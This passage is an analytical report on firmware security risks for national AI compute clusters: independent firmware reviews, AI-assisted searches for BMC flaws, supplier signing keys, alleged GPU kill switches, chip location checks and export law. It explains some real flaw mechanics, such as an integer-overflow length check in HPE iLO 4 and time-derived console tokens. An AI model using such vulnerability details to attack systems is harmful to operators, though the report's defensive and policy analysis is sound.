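The British centre worked largely as its designers intended, with capable staff, a cooperative supplier and a Board that reported bad news plainly. Yet after ten years, the government could not say with confidence that the equipment was safe. Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, because Britain could exclude it from a valuable market. A state that wants Nvidia's GPUs and has no comparable alternative would find it harder to demand the same access.

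### The industry's review scheme

In 2023, the Open Compute Project started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) scheme, which lets many customers rely on one independent review. Large cloud companies had already been hiring outside experts to audit their suppliers' firmware. But usually only the company that hired the experts benefited, according to the Microsoft post *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023).

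Under S.A.F.E., a device maker hires an approved review company. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the point of view of one such company, NCC Group. The reviewers receive internal design documents, circuit diagrams and source code, and they can question the engineers. They work out which attacks the device needs to resist, then look for flaws in individual components. If the review is broad enough, they also look for weaknesses in how the components interact and in the device's resistance to physical attack. In one recent review, NCC Group tried to make a device's main chip malfunction as it checked its firmware, and soon showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass secure boot this way.

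A review has no pass mark. The device maker gets a detailed private report and can fix the problems and ask for another test. The reviewers write a short public version only if the maker asks for one, and they can refuse if the maker withheld too much information. A buyer who finds no public report therefore can't tell whether nobody has reviewed the device or the maker chose not to publish the result.

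The scheme's "approved product" label could mislead a buyer. The Open Compute Project promises on its programme page to list a device under that label once the reviewer has submitted a report. The label means only that a competent company has reviewed this device with this firmware version, not that the device passed. A new version needs a follow-up review of whatever changed. Since new firmware is released about every two months, published reviews could easily lag behind the versions operators install.

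AMD was one of the first companies to try the scheme, with a prototype public report on its MI300X GPUs, and the memory maker SK hynix published one on a solid-state drive. A state could reasonably require such a report before buying any device for a cluster, including the drives. Requiring reports would cost it far less than a centre of its own.

#### Minimum requirements

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of minimum security requirements for each type of device. According to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes one company's review service, firmware must block rollback to older versions and carry signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. A root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result through SPDM. Servers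 need a dedicated root of trust that also controls secure boot and firmware updates.

Suppliers declare which requirements their devices meet, and S.A.F.E. reviewers check those declarations, according to the review company Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* page. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. A state therefore has to read the report, not just check for the label.

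The requirements address several failures described earlier. For example, the ban on older versions would block the downgrade attack on HPE's BMCs that Amnpardaz described. But a supplier could meet every requirement and still include a hidden function in the firmware.

#### The Caliptra audit

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their processors. Microsoft paid NCC Group to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023. The reviewers studied the permanent start-up code, the first replaceable program and the services that run afterwards (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). Among other things, they tried to bypass the firmware checks, make the chip omit a measurement undetected, and extract its secret key from small variations in its behaviour.

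NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in version 0.9 of Caliptra, and the developers addressed them before NCC Group published its summary. Finding them early mattered because nobody can correct permanent start-up code after the chip is made. Some flaws were to be expected in such an early version, but Caliptra has a narrow job, its developers are security specialists from large companies, and anyone can read its source code. It would be optimistic to assume that a closed BMC image with millions of lines of code has fewer vulnerabilities.

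### Taking firmware apart with AI models

Most suppliers do not offer their source code for review. In 2026 research, Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, totaling 61 gigabytes, and had AI models search them for flaws in a repeating process. Software unpacked each version and translated its machine code into approximate C. The models searched for suspicious code, then looked for evidence against each suspected flaw. Moore tested the remaining suspected flaws in an emulator, which imitates the BMC's hardware on an ordinary computer, and on real servers where possible.

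Of the 282 firmware versions, 168 (60 percent) could be unpacked into a complete file system. Six images from four manufacturers booted in an emulator of ASPEED's AST2600 chip, and Moore found two ways to bypass the login in these images without using a physical server. Nine physical servers were available for the final tests.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Leads from the first audits | 620 |
| Leads set aside early, such as default passwords and known flaws | 210 |
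| Leads tracked with evidence | 313 |
| Tracked leads still blocked in mid-July 2026 | 273 |
| Failed experiments | 396 |
| Confirmed findings | 123 |
| Confirmed findings rated critical or high | 23 |

The rows come from counts on different dates, so they do not add up, but they show that Moore recorded about three failed experiments for every confirmed finding and that many leads remained unresolved. Moore gives five examples of suspected flaws that turned out to be false. Three of these reached a draft advisory, and two went to a manufacturer, with caveats. In one case, the models flagged a possible way for an attacker to insert commands into emails, but a filter elsewhere in the program made the attempt harmless.

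The models processed 38 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, in a month. They generated 161 million of these, and the rest was input. Half of the total was used to measure how common the flaws were on the internet, which a state examining its own cluster would not need to do. Unpacking and analysing the firmware took 5 percent, and reproducing the flaws and running the firmware in emulators took 14 percent.

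Reading the code is therefore no longer the main expense for a state, and a few dozen programs would require much less reading than Moore's 282 versions. The harder part is confirming which suspected problems are real, which takes spare machines, working emulators and people who understand the hardware. A government could assemble these for one type of rack, probably at a small fraction of the cluster's cost.

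#### Images that resisted

For seven of the 40 manufacturers, no image opened into a complete file system. HPE's iLO was also difficult, because its firmware is a single 24-megabyte program for a specialised operating system, with no file system inside. When Moore loaded it into Ghidra, a standard reverse-engineering tool, the tool misread the layout and produced about 672 functions that did not exist. Moore had to rebuild the layout from a table inside the file before the analysis worked.

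The addresses in the result were still wrong for testing, because iLO's operating system loads the code elsewhere in memory. An attack aimed at the listed address had no visible effect, but the same attack ran code on the BMC once the address was corrected. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a real flaw as a false alarm, so a state should not treat a failed test as proof that the code is safe.

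Moore's results are also a poor guide to GPU firmware. The project covered BMCs and similar management devices, many of which run Linux, so both the researchers and the AI models were working with a familiar system. Firmware for a GPU's internal processors is much less familiar, and a state can't easily emulate the chip around it. If a supplier encrypts the image and keeps the key inside the chip, analysts must extract the key or the decrypted image before they can begin.

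#### Eight models on the same code

Moore compared eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, by giving each the part of iLO 4's firmware that handles IPMI. Moore tracked 12 weaknesses in this code and checked each one line by line.

| Weakness | Models that found it |
|---|---|
| Six weaknesses, including session keys written to a log | 8 of 8 each |
| No protection against repeated messages | 7 of 8 |
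| Integrity checks that a client can still negotiate away | 7 of 8 |
| Decryption before the message's integrity check | 5 of 8 |
| A short message that produces a wrong copy length | 3 of 8 |
| Sessions not tied to the caller's address | 1 of 8 |
| A secondary group of five weaknesses, one of which ends sessions | 1 of 8 |

On average, the eight models each found nine of the 12 flaws. They did worst on the more serious ones. Five missed a wrong copy length, which can cause the kind of memory error that lets an attacker run code. The scoring also had a category for models that described a security check the code did not contain. This is worse than missing a flaw, because it gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking.

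Moore recommends using several models and counting how many agree, which helps filter out false alarms. But a state that discarded every finding reported by only one model would have lost two of these 12. It is better to use agreement to decide which findings to test first.

The table also suggests that all eight models together can miss things. Suppose that each has a probability p of noticing a particular flaw and that their chances are independent. The probability that n models all miss it is:

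(1 − p)ⁿ

If eight models each independently have a one in eight chance of noticing a flaw, the probability that they all miss it is (7/8)⁸, or about 34 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because models trained on similar material tend to miss similar flaws. Newer models will find more of these flaws, but the same calculation will apply to the flaws that are hard for them to detect.

### What a search for flaws cannot prove

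The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects found in Huawei's products resulted from interference by the Chinese state. In April 2019 Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the latest British findings confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC's judgement covered only known defects, and HCSEC had not found them all. HCSEC also could not yet confirm that most of the products ran the source code it had reviewed.

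The NCSC was probably right that the defects it knew of were not deliberate. They were basic mistakes throughout the code, and any attacker who found them could use them, so they would poorly suit a government that wanted exclusive access. But a deliberate flaw would also be easy to hide in code with so many mistakes.

#### Flaws that look like accidents

The memory error that Moore found in iLO 4's remote login service shows how small a planted flaw can be when it is made to look like an ordinary mistake. The program should reject any packet longer than 2,048 bytes. It adds four to the length the sender gives and compares the sum with that limit. If the sender gives a length of 2,147,483,644, the sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest positive number the variable can hold. The program therefore treats the sum as a negative number, which is below the limit, and accepts the packet.

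A different number type would have prevented the error. There is no sign that anyone at HPE made it on purpose, but a saboteur could write exactly the same line, and no one could tell from the program that it was deliberate. The British centre found widespread mistakes of this type in Huawei's base station software, so one more there would not have attracted attention.

Weak random numbers are also a good way to disguise a deliberate flaw. One manufacturer's BMC protects its remote console with a token that looks like 32 random characters but is calculated entirely from the session's start time in whole seconds. Someone who knows the start time to within an hour has only 3,600 tokens to try, and the BMC does not lock them out for wrong guesses. Moore rates the flaw's severity as low because exploiting it requires an active console session, but generating an encryption key the same way would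 be far more serious.

Even a weakness that looks deliberate can have an innocent explanation. Moore found a demonstration password in an APC power-management product that works once someone uploads a certain file, and an encryption key in Dell's iDRAC 10 that a programmer had marked for removal before release. When Huawei fixed serious flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it also added a command that turned off the product's additional security checks. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed this to carelessness. Carelessness is the likelier explanation in each case, but a saboteur would also claim it.

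Reproducible builds can prove that a program came from certain source code, but they do not help here because that code may contain the deliberate mistake. They can also miss a hidden function if the evaluators use the supplier's compiler, because a hostile compiler could add the same function to both builds, which would then match. The evaluators can reduce that risk by getting the compiler from another source, if the code builds with it.

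#### Who benefits from cheaper searches

Attackers can use the same AI models as defenders, but they need only one usable flaw in any of the rack's programs and can keep it secret. A state that finds a flaw in closed, signed firmware usually has to report it to the supplier, wait for a new version and install it on thousands of machines. Until then, the state can only turn off the affected function or restrict access to it.

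Defenders can search a firmware image before installing it, and may get source code and documents that attackers lack. If everyone searches the same program for long enough, the easy flaws should run out. This is less likely with firmware that changes every two months, because each release can introduce new flaws. For now, cheap analysis probably helps attackers more when a cluster updates slowly, and defenders more when the operator can act on a finding within days.

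A supplier planning a deliberate flaw can also run the public models on its own code in advance and keep only a flaw that none of them detects. The probability calculation above does not apply to a flaw chosen this way. A state could respond with private tools, newer models and human experts whose methods the supplier does not know. It could also re-examine old firmware images whenever a better model appears, since the supplier can't alter the copies that the state has already stored.

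The state doesn't need to know whether a flaw was deliberate before it demands a fix. Fixing apparent mistakes also removes any that were planted, and cleaner code leaves fewer places to hide new ones. But the supplier writes and signs the fix as a new firmware image, which the reviewers also have to examine.

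## What the supplier's signing key lets it do

A state that finds a flaw in signed firmware needs the supplier to sign the fix with its key. The supplier can use the same key to sign changes that the state does not want. But a signature only means that a device will accept a file, and someone still has to get the file to the device. If the cluster has no internet connection, the difficulty of delivering the file is the state's main protection.

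### Installing a new image

A GB200 anywhere in the world should accept the same BMC image. A hostile image could reach an isolated cluster in four main ways: on the machines when they leave the factory, in an update carried in by the operator's staff, in a new GPU driver package (which includes GSP-RM, the GPU's main management program), or on a replacement part. The operator can refuse updates and new drivers, and can often install an approved version on a replacement part before using it. The factory image is harder to refuse because the operator can replace it only with another image from the same supplier.

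Once installed, a harmful function needs no outside signal to activate. It could wait for a date, a number of running hours or a particular kind of calculation. In December 2023, researchers from the Polish group Dragon Sector reported finding similar triggers in the control software of trains built by Newag, a Polish manufacturer. Some of the trains had failed to start after a competitor serviced them. According to the researchers, the software locked a train if it had stood still for too long or if satellite positioning placed it inside a competitor's workshop, and the locks worked without any connection to the manufacturer. Newag denied responsibility.

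### Withholding fixes

A supplier can withhold a fix by closing the buyer's account on its support portal. The buyer cannot refuse this or prevent it by isolating the cluster, because the supplier does not need to send anything to the machines. The machines then keep running with flaws that attackers can learn about from the updates other customers receive.

The United States has already restricted software updates and access for other products. When it put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, American companies needed a licence even to send Huawei software updates. The Commerce Department allowed updates for existing phones and networks under a temporary licence, which it let expire in August 2020. In May 2025 the department told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers. They complied within days, and restored access in July when the department lifted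 the restriction during trade talks.

If the supplier stopped providing firmware to a state, the state could probably still get it from another customer, because a package that works on one customer's GB200 should work on another's. A friendly government could pass on the files, although licence terms or export rules might forbid it. Replacement parts and help from the supplier's engineers would be harder to pass on.

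### Blocking older versions and switching functions off

The supplier gives each firmware image a security version number. The device stores the lowest number it will accept, often in fuses that it can change only once. After it installs an image that raises this minimum, it rejects any image with a lower number. This blocks downgrade attacks, but it also prevents an owner who dislikes an update from going back. An isolated buyer can avoid this by not installing the first image that raises the minimum, so its staff should check for such a change before every update.

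The supplier can also withdraw a certificate or a reference manifest. The device would keep working but fail attestation, at least after the owner's verifier received the new revocation list. A state with its own verifier could overrule that result, unlike a customer that depends on Nvidia's cloud service.

Nvidia has publicly used signed code to restrict what a GPU can do. In February 2021 it announced that its RTX 3060 gaming card would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. The driver recognised the mining calculation, and Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop owners from removing the limit. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit.

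Nvidia's limit on a gaming card shows that the company can make a GPU recognise one kind of work and slow it down, with no contact with Nvidia while it runs. The limit was public and applied only to a gaming card, so it is not evidence of a hidden switch in data-centre GPUs. Intel sold server processors with some functions turned off until the owner bought a licence. To add such a restriction to machines already in an isolated cluster, either company would still need someone to install the new code.

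### The dispute over the H20

China's government has made the most prominent accusation that Nvidia can disable its chips remotely. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor security risks in the H20. Nvidia designed this less powerful GPU for China to stay within American export limits. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks before the summons (Fortune 2025, carrying an Associated Press report).

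The CAC's statement, which TRT World quotes at length, claimed that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof.

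The claim about lawmakers was true. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. The same month, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. He also wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting. The CAC did not name its experts, but it may have had the Reuters report in mind. None of this established that the H20 had such a function. A company can have mature technology that it has not put into a product, and a proposed law is little evidence of what chips already on sale can do.

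Nvidia immediately told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. It explained its reasons in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The post mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, which criminals or hostile states would eventually find. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, which the NSA promoted in 1993. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and users trusted the chip less because the government had access.

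Nvidia accepts optional software that does monitoring and patching with the user's knowledge and consent, but it compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia's security argument against kill switches is sound, but its denial covers less than a state would need. A supplier with a signing key does not need a switch in the silicon, because it can write the function later and deliver it in an update. The signing key is also a single point of failure, which is Nvidia's own objection to kill switches. However, the customer can decline an update, but not a hidden radio command or a function that was there from the start.

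Nobody appears to have published firmware, network records or an analysis of the chip that shows a remote switch in an H20. In August 2025 a social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the claim that the chip could allow remote shutdown through a hardware backdoor, again without technical evidence. Chinese laboratories have had plenty of H20s to examine and a strong reason to publish a discovery, so their silence is some evidence that no such switch exists. But an inactive function is hard to find, and China might keep a discovery secret. Nvidia has no practical way to prove that its closed firmware contains no such function.

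### China's limits on foreign chips

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case about projects further along.

Security may not have been the main reason. The rule also guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market, and American export controls had already made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. Still, refusing to buy the hardware is the only way to fully remove the risk from a supplier's signing key, and few other governments have domestic chips to fall back on.

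Trade in 2026 remained small and uncertain. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that in early December the US government was still allowing sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, case by case. But Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

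### How a GPU's location can be checked

The American proposals that the CAC cited are meant to stop smuggling. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. As in attestation, a server sends the GPU a nonce to sign and return, but here the server is at a known place and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the distance to the GPU can be at most:

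distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of reply time therefore allows for at most 100 kilometres between the GPU and the server. If a GPU answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can make the GPU seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Without the signature, any computer near Singapore could answer in the GPU's place.

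Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a statement that Wccftech reported when Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company described the result as the country where a chip is operating. Most of such a system is ordinary software:

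| Part of the check | Where it runs | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and sending it out | A program on the host, with published source code | Read it, block it or remove it |
| Signing the evidence | The GPU's firmware, with a key built into the chip | Withhold the evidence, but not change the code |
| Timing replies and judging the evidence | The supplier's servers | See the result |
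| Inspecting the site | No software needed | Refuse entry, and risk losing supplies |

The program on the host is read-only, and Nvidia said in the December announcement that the program could not change how a GPU works. If an owner removes it, the GPU keeps working but Nvidia stops receiving reports. A location check would become a kill switch only if the firmware also required a recent successful check to run, and Nvidia has announced no such requirement.

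The reports can still be sensitive. The program continuously sends Nvidia data on GPU use, power, errors and network links. Someone at Nvidia could probably work out from this data when a large training run began, how many GPUs it used and whether it was going well. A state that wanted to keep its project secret would have reason to object even if the software could not harm a machine.

### From optional to required

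When Nvidia announced the software, it called the service optional and said customers would install it themselves. In November 2026 it made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds, by which time the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. If that is right, a provider can refuse, but refusing would do its business some harm.

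Nvidia's requirement does not cover a government that owns its machines. An isolated national cluster could not answer timed messages, so inspection would be the obvious alternative. Nvidia already sends people to customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be, and it plans to continue. Some governments would find visiting inspectors more intrusive than software.

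In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply worldwide the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPUs, which concern customers who use the chips over a network without owning them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists Malaysia and Singapore among the countries the rules address. Nvidia is extending the rules to customers elsewhere and also supports a law that would give the rules a firmer legal basis. A government that asks whether Washington could compel Nvidia to act should also consider what Nvidia will do voluntarily.

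### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking a condition of export. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable and using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

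Commerce would decide whether that mechanism is in software, firmware or hardware, or is physical, such as regular audits at the customer's site. The bill therefore allows a firmware check without requiring one. The quoted clauses require a way to detect diversion, but not a way to disable the chip. A foreign buyer would not know what it had to accept until Commerce wrote the rules.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other China measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House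 and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the three bills needed before leaders could attach them to the defence package. The package's 8 December text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had no bill number, so the Chip Security Act was not in force then.

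#### Arguments for and against

Supporters point to smuggling, which is real. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion. That figure comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The summary also describes a letter in which three developers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit.

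The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026 and fears that they would reduce exports. Its point about feasibility now looks weak, because Nvidia's own service already does a good part of what they would require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, also reports that Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster supports the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

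The objection about exports is stronger. A law that puts an American security mechanism in exported machines, even a harmless one, will not reassure a government that already worries about Nvidia's key. A mechanism in firmware would also add privileged code in which attackers could find flaws. Both problems would be smaller if Commerce accepted open software or physical checks.

Rehman, by contrast, criticises the bill as too weak. Regular inspections give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive, so Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing.

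### What governments can order

American law makes it easier for the government to stop a supplier from helping a foreign customer than to force the supplier to attack one. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export software as well as hardware. It could use this power to cut a country off from firmware updates, much as it did with Huawei and the chip-design companies.

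The legal basis for an order to sign a harmful image would be much less certain. The closest public precedent is from 2016, when the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone belonged to his employer, the county, which agreed to the search. A judge ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. In a separate case that year, a judge in New York held that the Act did not allow such an order. No higher court settled the question.

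The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a secret court order companies to give technical assistance with surveillance. The Act concerns collecting information, not destroying machines. No public case has tested whether an order could extend to the firmware of a cluster abroad, and because the orders are secret, outsiders would not necessarily know if the government had tried to obtain one.

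China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is worded more broadly, and its Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei obtained an opinion from a Chinese law firm that no Chinese law obliges it to install backdoors. Even if that reading is correct, a Chinese company would be much less able than Apple to defy its government in public. Chinese rules from 2021 also require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The Chinese state can therefore learn about a flaw in a Chinese server's firmware well before foreign owners have a fix.

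Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies that exporters need a permit to supply. A separate mobilisation law allows the government to requisition resources in a war. Neither law was written with firmware signing in mind. Control over ASPEED would give Taiwan less power than control over Nvidia gives the United States, because the server maker, not the BMC chip maker, normally signs the BMC firmware. ASPEED's power comes mostly from designing future chips and deciding whether to ship them.

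### Commercial caution and a crisis

Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to abuse its signing key. A malicious image with a valid signature would be unusually good evidence against the company, because outsiders could check the signature and anyone who had kept a copy could publish it. Nvidia could say that someone had stolen the key, but that would do little to reassure its customers. Every foreign government would have a reason to buy elsewhere, and Nvidia would lose sales for years over an operation that benefited only the US government.

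The company has also resisted lawmakers when sales were at stake. In 2025 it lobbied successfully, with the White House's support, against the Gain AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict chip exports through the defence bill. A year later it supported limits set by Congress, and Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang of the change at the December hearing. Because the president was on the company's side in 2025, that fight is weak evidence of whether it would refuse a request from the president.

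In a crisis, a government might accept the loss of Nvidia's foreign sales, for example if it believed that a rival was close to a decisive advantage in AI or if a war had begun. It would need the cooperation of only the few people who can write the image and get it signed. In November, Nvidia announced a national security team, with staff who had held government posts, to work with the intelligence community. Such contacts are normal for a company of its importance and have legitimate uses, such as learning about smuggling, but they would also make an informal request easier.

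The most likely form of pressure is an open cut-off of updates, parts and support, because it has a clear legal basis and recent precedents, and a government can reverse it in a negotiation. A hidden function is less likely because it is legally doubtful, hard to keep secret and probably usable only once. It would also have to be installed before the crisis, since an isolated state that expected a crisis would stop installing updates.

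## Replacing the firmware or the hardware under it

A state that runs its own firmware on a device no longer depends on the supplier's signing key. Several large buyers already write their own BMC firmware, but nobody outside Nvidia has publicly shown modified firmware running in the protected processors of a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU.

### Open software for management controllers

Facebook, now Meta, started OpenBMC in 2014, after its engineers grew tired of waiting for a supplier to change the closed BMC software in a network switch they were designing. It published the code a year later. Larabel (2024) reported in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* that by September 2024 Nvidia was using OpenBMC in its AI servers and BlueField cards, AMD on its reference boards, and Supermicro in some of its servers.

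Google's *Supported machines*, a copy of OpenBMC's hardware list, includes Nvidia's GB200 and machines from IBM, HPE and the Chinese company ByteDance. The list carries a warning that no one guarantees how much works on any of them, so a state could not assume that the public code would produce a usable GB200 controller. But the entry for Catalina, Meta's own rack design for the GB200, suggests that a buyer large enough to design its own rack can run its own BMC software beside Nvidia's GPUs. The HMC on Nvidia's board presumably still runs Nvidia's firmware.

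OpenBMC's licence lets companies add closed parts and sell the result. Dell's version, Open Server Manager, adds a hardware root of trust, Dell's update system and log files for Dell's support staff, according to a promotional report by Principled Technologies. AMI (2025) sells an OpenBMC edition of MegaRAC with a support contract. So a buyer who hears that a server runs OpenBMC should still ask for the complete source code and build instructions for the version on that machine.

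Maintaining a separate version of the firmware takes a permanent team. The change log of Google's own BMC firmware shows more than 40 changes in about three weeks, and release 26.46 went through at least five numbered builds.

#### Moving OpenBMC to an HPE server

The most detailed public account of this work comes from Canopy, a version of OpenBMC that the German company 9elements is adapting to HPE's ProLiant Gen11 servers. These servers use HPE's own BMC chip, so the developers could use code for ASPEED's chips only as a starting point. Canopy (2026) describes 67 patches to the Linux kernel and a new driver for reading the power supplies. The developers also rewrote the software for the channel between the BMC and the host's boot firmware, without copying HPE's code.

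By March 2026, Canopy supported more than 12 server models. It could switch hosts on and off, control the fans and answer Redfish requests, but it had no remote console or IPMI and could not update the host's boot firmware. A month later, its automated tests covered the remote console.

The developers test every change on an emulated board and on a real HPE server. Emulation can catch a broken login rule, but it can't show whether the fans respond correctly to heat. After accepting a change, they run a longer set of tests on the server, including one that fails if the BMC takes more than 80 seconds to show its start-up message. A state would need a similar test bench for every type of board, because a mistake in fan or power control could damage thousands of machines at once.

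9elements' *Canopy BMC* calls the April 2026 release a snapshot for early adopters and gives a June target for the public release. A small specialist team can evidently do this work in a reasonable time, at least on a server whose maker permits it.

An older project, LibreBMC, also opened the hardware. The OpenPOWER Foundation presented the design in 2022. It puts the controller on a standard plug-in management card, so an owner could replace the whole controller on servers with the right slot without redesigning the board. LibreBMC doesn't appear to have reached large-scale use.

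### Whose signature the board accepts

Source code is of little use to an owner if the board rejects firmware built from it. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, IBM, 2018) explains that whoever installs the key for checking firmware controls what runs. Manufacturers often use fuses to make the choice of key permanent. For example, the industry group CHIPS Alliance reserves 384 bits of fuses for a hash of the manufacturer's keys in its specification for Caliptra, the open root of trust that NCC Group audited.

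The owner's position depends on which signatures the device requires:

| Signature required | Can the owner block a new supplier image? | Can the owner install its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's only | Only by keeping it away from the device | No |
| Supplier's and owner's | Yes, by not signing it | No |
| Owner's only | Yes | Yes |

On some servers, HPE lets customers reach the last row of the table. The owner needs the private key from HPE's Transfer of Ownership process to build a Canopy image that an HPE server will start. HPE advertises that the server's hardware root of trust also protects OpenBMC, and that customers can switch back to iLO later. A state could use such servers for a cluster's storage and administration even if the cluster's GPU racks offered nothing similar.

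#### How ownership transfer works

Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, wrote a general design for ownership transfer for the Open Compute Project. It works as follows:

1. A new device holds only the supplier's keys.
2. The owner installs a public key for checking firmware. The device forgets this key when it loses power.
3. To make the key permanent, the owner installs a second public key that locks the first.
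4. To unlock the device later, the owner asks it for a challenge, signs the challenge offline with the second private key and returns it.

The challenge can be a fresh random number, a number unique to the device or a fixed value. A fixed value is convenient for a fleet, but someone who captured one signed answer could reuse it on every machine with the same value and key. A state should choose random challenges, even though they take more work.

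Hillier and Zhang's design requires the owner's signature in addition to the supplier's, if the supplier requires one. That gives the owner a veto but no power to write a fix. The veto would still stop an intruder who stole Nvidia's key, or a technician with an unapproved update, from installing an image that the state had not signed. It would not stop a hidden function in an image that the state had reviewed and signed.

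The design also lets the supplier remove the owner's keys during repair without the owner's permission, because owners sometimes lose their keys. The device then trusts only the supplier again. A supplier may offer owners a way to disable this override, but an owner who disables it and loses the unlocking key may have to scrap the device. Changing owners also resets the minimum firmware version to the supplier's baseline, so the device may accept older images again. Attestation could reveal both changes if the device reports its ownership status, as Hillier and Zhang recommend.

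The first person to install a key doesn't have to prove they own the device. This makes it much easier to set up thousands of machines, but someone who intercepted a shipment or controlled the BMC could install their own key first. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk and rely on attestation and repair to deal with it.

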